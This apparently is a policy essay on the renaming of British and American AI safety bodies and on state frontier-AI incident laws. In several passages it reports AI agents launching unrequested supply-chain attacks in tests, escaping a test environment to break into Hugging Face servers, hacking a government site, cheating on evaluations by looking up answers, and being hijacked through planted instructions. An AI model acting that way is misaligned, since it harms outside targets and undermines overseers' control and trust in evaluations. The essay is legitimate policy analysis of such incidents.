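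On 28 September 2026 the institute reported on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The testers worked entirely in simulation and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous hacking. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra attacked targets through software or suppliers they relied on, which is known as a supply-chain attack, and completed the attack. Nobody had requested it, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

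The simulated attacks harmed no real organisation, and the rate for Astra does not apply to the product that customers use, which has its filters on. Turning the filters off is still a sensible way to find out what a model will do by itself, and the difference between the two models is large, at more than four to one. The 29.2 per cent here and the 8 per cent from July do not show that agents became worse over the summer, because the two tests took place in different environments.

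Both results concern misalignment, because the agents pursued aims that nobody had given them. The institute also describes such events in terms of alignment. Its post on monitoring lists an incident "during AISI's own testing" among recent cases in which systems did not behave as intended, and links to an investigation of the "alignment failures" involved.

A security institute still had good reason to publish these findings. The agents did, or simulated, the kind of thing that security staff deal with every day. Tests of hacking ability are also a likely place for misalignment to appear, because an evaluator who wants to know how much a model could help a criminal has to give it tools and targets, and can then see whether it stays within its instructions.

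### New money and a unit for rogue agents

Ministers soon began to treat misbehaving agents as a security problem. Professional Security (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute an additional £120 million in the October 2026 Budget and set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents". The article does not report which department will run the unit or how it will divide the work with the institute. Two weeks before the Budget, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would help develop ways to respond to and contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

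The unit has "Security" in its name, but its task is to deal with misaligned behaviour. The government did not stress this when it explained the spending. In The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Narayan speaks of "emerging threats, from cyberattacks to biological risks", and the government's statement also mentions cyber, biological and "AI-enabled" threats. But the same article reports as background that an OpenAI model, with no criminal behind it, had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website.

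Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable calls the label "rogue" "a dangerous way of deflecting blame" in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. His point is fair. A rogue agent sounds like an independent wrongdoer, but a company built the agent, gave it its tools and failed to contain it. The new unit will need to look for the faulty design or the missing barrier, as safety engineers would, if its investigations are to prevent the next incident.

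The extra money adds to a budget that was already large by international standards. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the allocation of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The two articles on the £120 million do not give the number of years it covers, so it is hard to tell how fast the institute will grow. They also do not give a breakdown of the sum between misuse, misalignment and other subjects.

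### The directors' letter of November 2026

A month after the Budget, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about where they thought AI was heading. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated 29 November. Burnham asked them to make it public, and Downing Street published it the next day as a letter from the institute (AI Security Institute, 2026).

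Its main subject is loss of control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the central passages. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were still "highly uncertain", but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

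The institute has measured how well AI can hack. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a year, the length of the tasks grows nearly threefold if it doubles every eight months and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

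These numbers show that one capability is growing quickly, which supports only half of the directors' argument. Their conclusion also requires oversight to grow more slowly. The institute's best published evidence for this is its finding that systems are becoming harder to monitor, which it released three days after the date of the letter. Neither line of research shows that a system could improve itself without people, and the directors were right to say how uncertain they were.

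On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the letter and read out their words about uncertainty. 10 Downing Street's press release on his appearance, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, omits the caveat. It describes "a dangerous tipping point" and sets out his demand that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain was to chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute would publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. At home, he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

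The government had left loss of control out of its press release on the new name, but it was now the prime minister's main message about AI, and he had taken it from the institute. His office also used the word "safety" again, to describe the planned compact and the aim of the institute's work abroad. The more recent press release discusses both loss of control and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham thought attackers had carried out with the help of AI tools. If he was right, the attack was a case of misuse, not loss of control. For a government concerned with threats to the country, the two subjects belong together, although they need different defences, such as alignment and monitoring of agents for loss of control and better passwords for attacks.

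### Testing without legal powers

The institute can test unreleased models only if companies hand them over, although Rishi Sunak told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel them, and that giving it one would take legislation.

The institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, which still called the body the "AI Safety Institute", repeated a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British testers. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Later that month, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from the institute until American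 agencies had finished their own reviews. British access resumed after 17 days, and in October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute had lost access despite having a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart.

A British law could require companies to submit models as a condition of selling in Britain, but it could not resolve a conflict with instructions from Washington. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, proposed a similar condition to ITPro, under which companies would have to be transparent to operate in the country. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a contributor went further and called for a ban on building AI more capable than people, with the institute as the "regulator of choice". The contributor also criticised ministers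 for not yet introducing a bill to fulfil their manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face during a test, a parliamentary committee also asked, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, on 7 September to press for a meeting it had first requested in July.

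There are also reasons to keep the institute out of regulation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies that share models freely with researchers might share less with a regulator that can punish them, and might stop warning it early about problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest expanding the institute differently, by having it help British firms become trusted private testers of AI. They write that even this would exceed its present remit "as a security research body" and would need a deliberate political decision.

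The government has so far chosen to work through a cybersecurity bill. In October 2026 Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks as well as attacks that use AI. They would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and make sure that someone can properly review serious AI incidents. If Parliament passes them, loss of control, a concern that began in AI safety research, will enter British law through a cybersecurity act. Much will depend on details such as which organisations have to report. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the focus on reporting but warned against heavy-handed regulation.

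Under reporting duties, officials would learn about failures after they happen, whereas the institute tries to find them before release. Narayan also advised companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. In its summary of the bill, Downing Street mentions tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but no new status or name for the institute, which remains a directorate of the technology department. Kyle changed the name in a speech and a press release, so a minister could presumably change it again without a bill, but only Parliament can give the institute the power to demand a model.

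## How the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute

The American government has twice renamed the US AI Safety Institute, its counterpart to the British institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither new name contains "safety" or "security".

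The Commerce Department set up the original institute in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models and follow the administration's testing guidelines. NIST lists two joint studies with the British institute from this period, and draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks.

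That guidance was mostly about deliberate harm. NIST's second draft sets out objectives and practices for managing "misuse risks", with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. If security means protection against deliberate harm, an institute with "safety" in its name was already doing security work. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, used both words in a NIST notice about a research grant, referring to the "safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI".

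### The statement of 3 June 2025

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced the first change. "Safety" appears in the statement only in the old name. "Security" appears seven times as a separate word, including four times in "national security" and once in the name of the Department of Homeland Security. It also appears within "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity".

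Lutnick used "national security" in two opposite ways. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The remarks are consistent if Lutnick objected to rules that officials justify by national security, but not to voluntary tests for threats to it.

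The department gave CAISI six tasks:

| Task | What it is meant to deal with |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Attacks on AI systems |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Misuse, with cyber, biological and chemical threats as the examples |
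| Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | America's position relative to its rivals |
| Assess security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' systems | Backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models |
| Coordinate with other agencies, including the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies | Shared methods and evaluations |
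| Represent American interests abroad | "Burdensome" foreign regulation, and American dominance of AI standards |

The first task is about security as engineers use the word. The second and fifth are about national security. The third and sixth are largely about competition, and a government could pursue them even if AI posed no danger.

In the second task, the department tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It doesn't define "demonstrable" in the statement, but the word probably means that a test can show the danger. For example, evaluators can ask a model how to make a nerve agent and have chemists grade the answer. The word probably doesn't mean that the harm must already have happened, because the list includes chemical weapons, where the worry is mostly about attacks that nobody has yet carried out with AI's help.

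On that reading, the limit excludes risks supported only by argument, such as the prospect that a future system will escape human control, but it doesn't exclude all misalignment. OpenAI's agents demonstrated a risk in July 2026 when they left their test environment and broke into a server at Hugging Face. But some forms of misalignment are inherently hard to demonstrate. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, an evaluator who accepts only demonstrated risks won't find its misalignment.

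The description of this task also limits the evaluations to capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". This excludes accidents in ordinary use, such as a chatbot giving patients the wrong drug dose or a hiring model preferring men. Such faults are easy to demonstrate, but even overwhelming evidence would not bring them within this task, because they are not of a size or kind that threatens the state.

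The statement comes closest to describing misalignment in the fourth task, where the department asks CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in connection with "adversaries' AI systems". A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model to change its behaviour. American models can also hide their behaviour, but no task directs CAISI to check them for this. The statement's introduction does mention "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", so CAISI had some room to examine American systems too.

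### Whether the mission continued

Lutnick objected to the old arrangement because, he said, censorship and regulation had held innovators back. The statement contains no example of censorship by the institute, which had been testing models by agreement with their developers. He may have meant Biden's wider AI policy, but President Donald Trump had already revoked several of Biden's orders in January. The department did not immediately answer CIO Dive's questions about how the new agency would differ from the old one.

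The argument about standards is stronger, because companies that sell AI in many countries have an interest in common technical standards, and a single testing office in Washington saves them from dealing with several agencies. Trade groups welcomed the change. According to CIO Dive, the Information Technology Industry Council said that keeping the emphasis on voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security. The council apparently did not expect CAISI to abandon the institute's methods.

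Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also saw continuity. In a statement his group published (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), he wrote of the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. He worried that lawmakers might not give CAISI enough resources and authority.

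Carvao disagreed. The day after the announcement, he saw the emphasis moving "from safety to secure innovation". A month later, he wrote that the renaming marked a deeper change in national priorities (Carvao, 2025). He contrasted a policy of reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public with one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Carson was describing the work and Carvao its purpose, so both could be right. An evaluator can run the same hacking test to find out whether a model is dangerous or whether China is catching up.

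CAISI's own account of its purpose supports Carvao. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the "secure deployment" of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list has no separate entry for harm that American systems might do.

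### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models serve both purposes. CAISI tested several models from DeepSeek in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On 8 July 2026, it completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with American models in tests of science, mathematics, programming and hacking. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented servers. One hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible steps towards full control of the program, and the score is the share of these steps that the model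 achieves across all the vulnerabilities.

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: steps towards a working attack | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles solved | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: tests passed after rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

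CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking, a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking. The British institute found a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models on cyber tasks, so the two governments' measurements roughly agree.

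The assessment also contradicted a sales claim by Z.ai, which had placed its model, GLM-5.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote. Developers could not have trained a model on the questions because CAISI has not published them. Buyers would want this information regardless of their views on safety or China.

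The assessment also covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI gave each model a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted attacks in them. It chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of model, task and type of document. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

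GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building real attacks without a stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

In comparing safeguards, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, as the public gets them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service. CAISI warns that results might differ on Z.ai's service. Testing without those filters still makes sense for judging misuse, since a criminal can download the model. The results are a less reliable guide for a company that plans to buy access from Z.ai.

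These tests cover misuse and attacks on the system. The assessment includes no test for backdoors, although the fourth task in the June statement mentions them by name. It also includes no test of whether GLM-5.2 pursues aims of its own. CAISI's best-known work on that kind of behaviour concerned American models.

### Models that cheat in tests

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) described how models had cheated in CAISI's tests. CAISI had built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations. It wanted to improve its measurements, because a model that cheats can appear more capable than it is.

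One set of cases came from Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges in which a model has to break into a system and find a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. In its results for 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI counted three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 got the answer from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 instances, the model found a published solution and submitted the flag from it. CAISI found no such instances among nine other models, including three Chinese ones. It had run some models more often than others, so the counts don't measure how prone each model is to cheating.

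The models in these four cases earned points in a way their testers had not intended, which is a mild form of misalignment. Four cases are not many, and looking up an answer harms nobody. CAISI did not need the word "safety" to study this behavior, because cheating also spoils the measurements that a standards office is supposed to produce. But such an office would have less reason to investigate a model that deceived its users outside a test, without affecting any score.

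CAISI also did some work on failures that don't involve an attacker. In 2025 it held three workshops on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The resulting report (NIST, 2026), which also draws on a literature review, records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A hospital could use these methods to detect that its chatbot is giving wrong doses. The report's stated purpose includes "supporting confident AI adoption", which fits CAISI's new mandate better than protecting patients would.

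### Security guidance for rogue agents

The security of AI agents was a second subject through which CAISI could address misalignment. When NIST asked for public comments on it, Egan and Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed CAISI's "prescient focus" on the subject. They thought the main difficulty was trust, because agents now work for long periods with little supervision. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems can deceive their evaluators, used the consultation on security to raise its own concern, loss of control. It asked the government to address the dangers of agents that companies use internally, especially to automate AI research.

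In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), explained that the federal AI Action Plan had asked for the workshop because the government should plan for what happens "if systems fail", which they can do without being attacked. NIST's announcement of its workshop report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), listed attacks on AI systems separately from harms through "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI.

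NIST is also considering separating security from safety in its guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, its main incident-response guide may gain a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. MeriTalk notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong answers or unsafe decisions. Except for misuse, an engineer would call the subjects of Part B safety, but NIST's headings don't use the word.

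The clearest definition came in October 2026, when the centre published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that breach the limits of their task or the controls that keep people in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do it. The agencies therefore do not treat misbehaviour caused by a planted instruction or a deliberate backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident.

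The agencies then distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of harm, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. If an agent logs in to a server with a stolen password, that is a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the server's owner. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

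An official American document therefore uses both tests from engineering, intent and direction, under the name "control". The definition covers misaligned agents well, but it leaves out many ordinary accidents. If a nurse asks a chatbot for a dose and it gives the wrong one, it has stayed within its task but done it badly, so NIST would have to deal with that failure elsewhere, perhaps in Part B.

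The October guidance also goes beyond the June 2025 statement, in which the Commerce Department linked covert behaviour to adversaries' systems. The guidance's definition of a control incident applies to an agent from any country. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) gives examples such as agents that bypass network restrictions or move sensitive data without permission. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, and its practices are voluntary.

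### Money, staff and legal footing

CAISI's access to American models still depends on voluntary agreements. In 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release and to conduct research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. NIST lists further joint work with the British institute, under both bodies' new names, and an agreement to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy. On this evidence, Carson was right that testing would continue.

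He was also right to worry about resources. ABC News calls the centre "tiny" and puts its funding at $10 million a year. The Trump administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

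CAISI's legal basis also seems weak. In the June 2025 statement, the department cited Trump's direction but no act of Congress, and gave CAISI no power to compel companies to do anything. The secretary reshaped the agency by announcement, and a secretary can redirect it the same way without asking Congress.

Trump changed the government's vocabulary a second time in September 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the order's stated reason is that the new term better reflects the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, which many of them fear nobody could control. But for now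 the order covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explains.

The centre's tasks did not change with this name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page keeps the focus on "demonstrable risks" and the link between covert behaviour and adversaries.

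The centre's place in government changed that autumn. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. According to TechRadar, its remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches. The task force therefore covers much of the centre's work. The members named in Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

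On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in *The Information* that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

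Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The critics' fear is harder to dismiss because the centre had already stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. The centre did publish the October guidance, but that was advice for companies and didn't show the public how particular models behave, as evaluations do. Carvao had predicted in 2025 that public accountability would weaken, and by late 2026 this was the best-supported part of his argument.

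### The international network

Governments that worked together on AI testing also dropped "safety" from the name of their network. Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It remains unclear which government asked for the change and why.

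By then Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so "Network of AI Safety Institutes" no longer fitted two of its leading members. This explains why the network needed a new name better than it explains why it chose this one. "Security" would have suited the British institute, but the American centre did not use that word either, and governments are often reluctant to share what they know about security. They can discuss how to run a fair test without revealing what they found or agreeing on which dangers matter most. Under the new name, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions about measurement. Members can apply such practices to bomb recipes, rogue agents or wrong drug doses, but the name does not commit them to any of these.

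## Safety and security in American state laws

On 12 June 2025, nine days after Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the name of the federal AI institute, New York state senator Gounardes announced in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) that the senate had passed his bill. He compared it to the seatbelts and airbags in a car, which protect people in accidents, but most of the dangers in question were not accidents. The law firm Willkie's summary, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), lists "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction".

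By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing one regulatory template. Two of them have "safety" in their titles, and all three require companies to report "critical safety incidents", a term that covers some incidents involving theft or weapons as well as failures of control.

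### How the wording changed

California's first attempt at such a law was SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The California Legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks including deeper inequality, misinformation, and a loss of control that might end in human extinction. The April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), provided for a public computing cluster for research into the "safe and secure deployment" of large models.

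After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its official title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains neither "safe" nor "secure". In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the planned computing cluster is for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". As a separate word, "security" appears only in "national security", each time as a reason for care in sharing information. The name of the event that companies must report includes "safety", and the law is still known as a safety law despite its title, as in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

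New York went through a similar change. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as passed in June 2025, required each large developer to have a "safety and security protocol". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed on the understanding that legislators would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to replace the whole text with that of California's SB 53 or veto it. The compromise used much of that law's text. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

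The amendments in the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828* replace "safety and security protocol" with "frontier AI framework", and the "safety incident" of 2025 with "critical safety incident". Illinois adopted both new terms in SB 315, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), he praised it for "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth".

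State legislators mostly kept "safety" in the names of their laws and dropped "security", the reverse of what the British government did. But all three laws still require a large developer's framework to describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from both its own staff and outsiders.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define the term using the same four events, in almost the same words. One event is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has its own definition covering three kinds of conduct by a model. The table lists these three kinds separately.

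| Event | Kind | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Theft or unauthorised access | Death or bodily injury |
| A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Misuse | Catastrophic harm |
| A model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Loss of control, or misuse if a person set the model loose on purpose | Catastrophic harm |
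| A model evades the control of its developer or user | Loss of control | Catastrophic harm |
| People lose control of a model in any other way | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Deception by a model | None, but the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Catastrophic harm means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

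The definition therefore covers both safety and security in the engineering senses, but less of each than the headings might suggest. Misuse counts only on an enormous scale, so the definition does not cover a model helping a criminal with a fraudulent letter. Hacking counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. That clause would probably not cover a gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's computers, even though California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking as one of their concerns.

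The definitions in the three laws leave out almost all ordinary accidents. If a chatbot gave a nurse the wrong drug dose and the patient died, the model would not have evaded or deceived anyone. A lawyer might argue that the hospital had lost control of it, since none of the three laws defines "loss of control", but that would stretch the phrase a long way. Even a malfunction that killed a hundred people would have to fit one of the three kinds of catastrophic conduct, and an innocent mistake would not be murder if a person made it. The legislators mention both "malicious uses and malfunctions" in SB 53's opening findings, but their definition includes malfunctions only where the model escapes control, acts as a criminal would or deceives its developer.

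These "safety" laws cover accidents least, though an engineer who read only the titles would expect accidents to come first. The laws are closer in subject to the British institute's list of serious risks than to a traditional safety code.

The legislators left national security to the federal government. None of the three states counts risks from the federal government's lawful activity as catastrophic risks, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract.

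### Who reports what to whom

Every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must report incidents. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, have further duties, such as publishing a framework.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official title | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) |
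| Event to report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
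| Open to public records requests | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, so a small company with a very large model must report but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

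Large developers also report to the state, normally every three months, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. These reports are the only regular way officials might learn of trouble before anyone is hurt.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. Large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish the report with redactions. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, but the enacted law requires none.

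### Stolen weights and an evasive agent

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers. None of the three laws requires an incident report until the theft results in death or injury. If the thief later uses the model to help make a poison and someone dies, the theft becomes a "critical safety incident" in all three states. If he uses it to empty bank accounts, the theft usually does not count, however much he takes. It would count only if the model itself stole the money without meaningful oversight and the losses exceeded $1 billion.

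The company would have had to report the theft much sooner under the RAISE Act of 2025. The New York State Legislature's original definition of a "safety incident" required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so nobody had to be hurt before the company reported it. The compliance company Global Relay's examples include theft of a model, unauthorised access to it, autonomous behaviour that no user requested and the failure of technical controls. The casualty threshold for critical harm was higher, at 100 people instead of 50, according to ASIS International's *New York's RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers*.

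The amendment removed that early warning. This seems to me a design mistake, especially for theft, because a company cannot take back a file that someone has copied, and a report made after the first injury comes too late to prevent that injury.

A large developer can still face a fine if the theft shows that it did not follow the cybersecurity practices in its own framework, but these laws do not require it to report the theft to the state.

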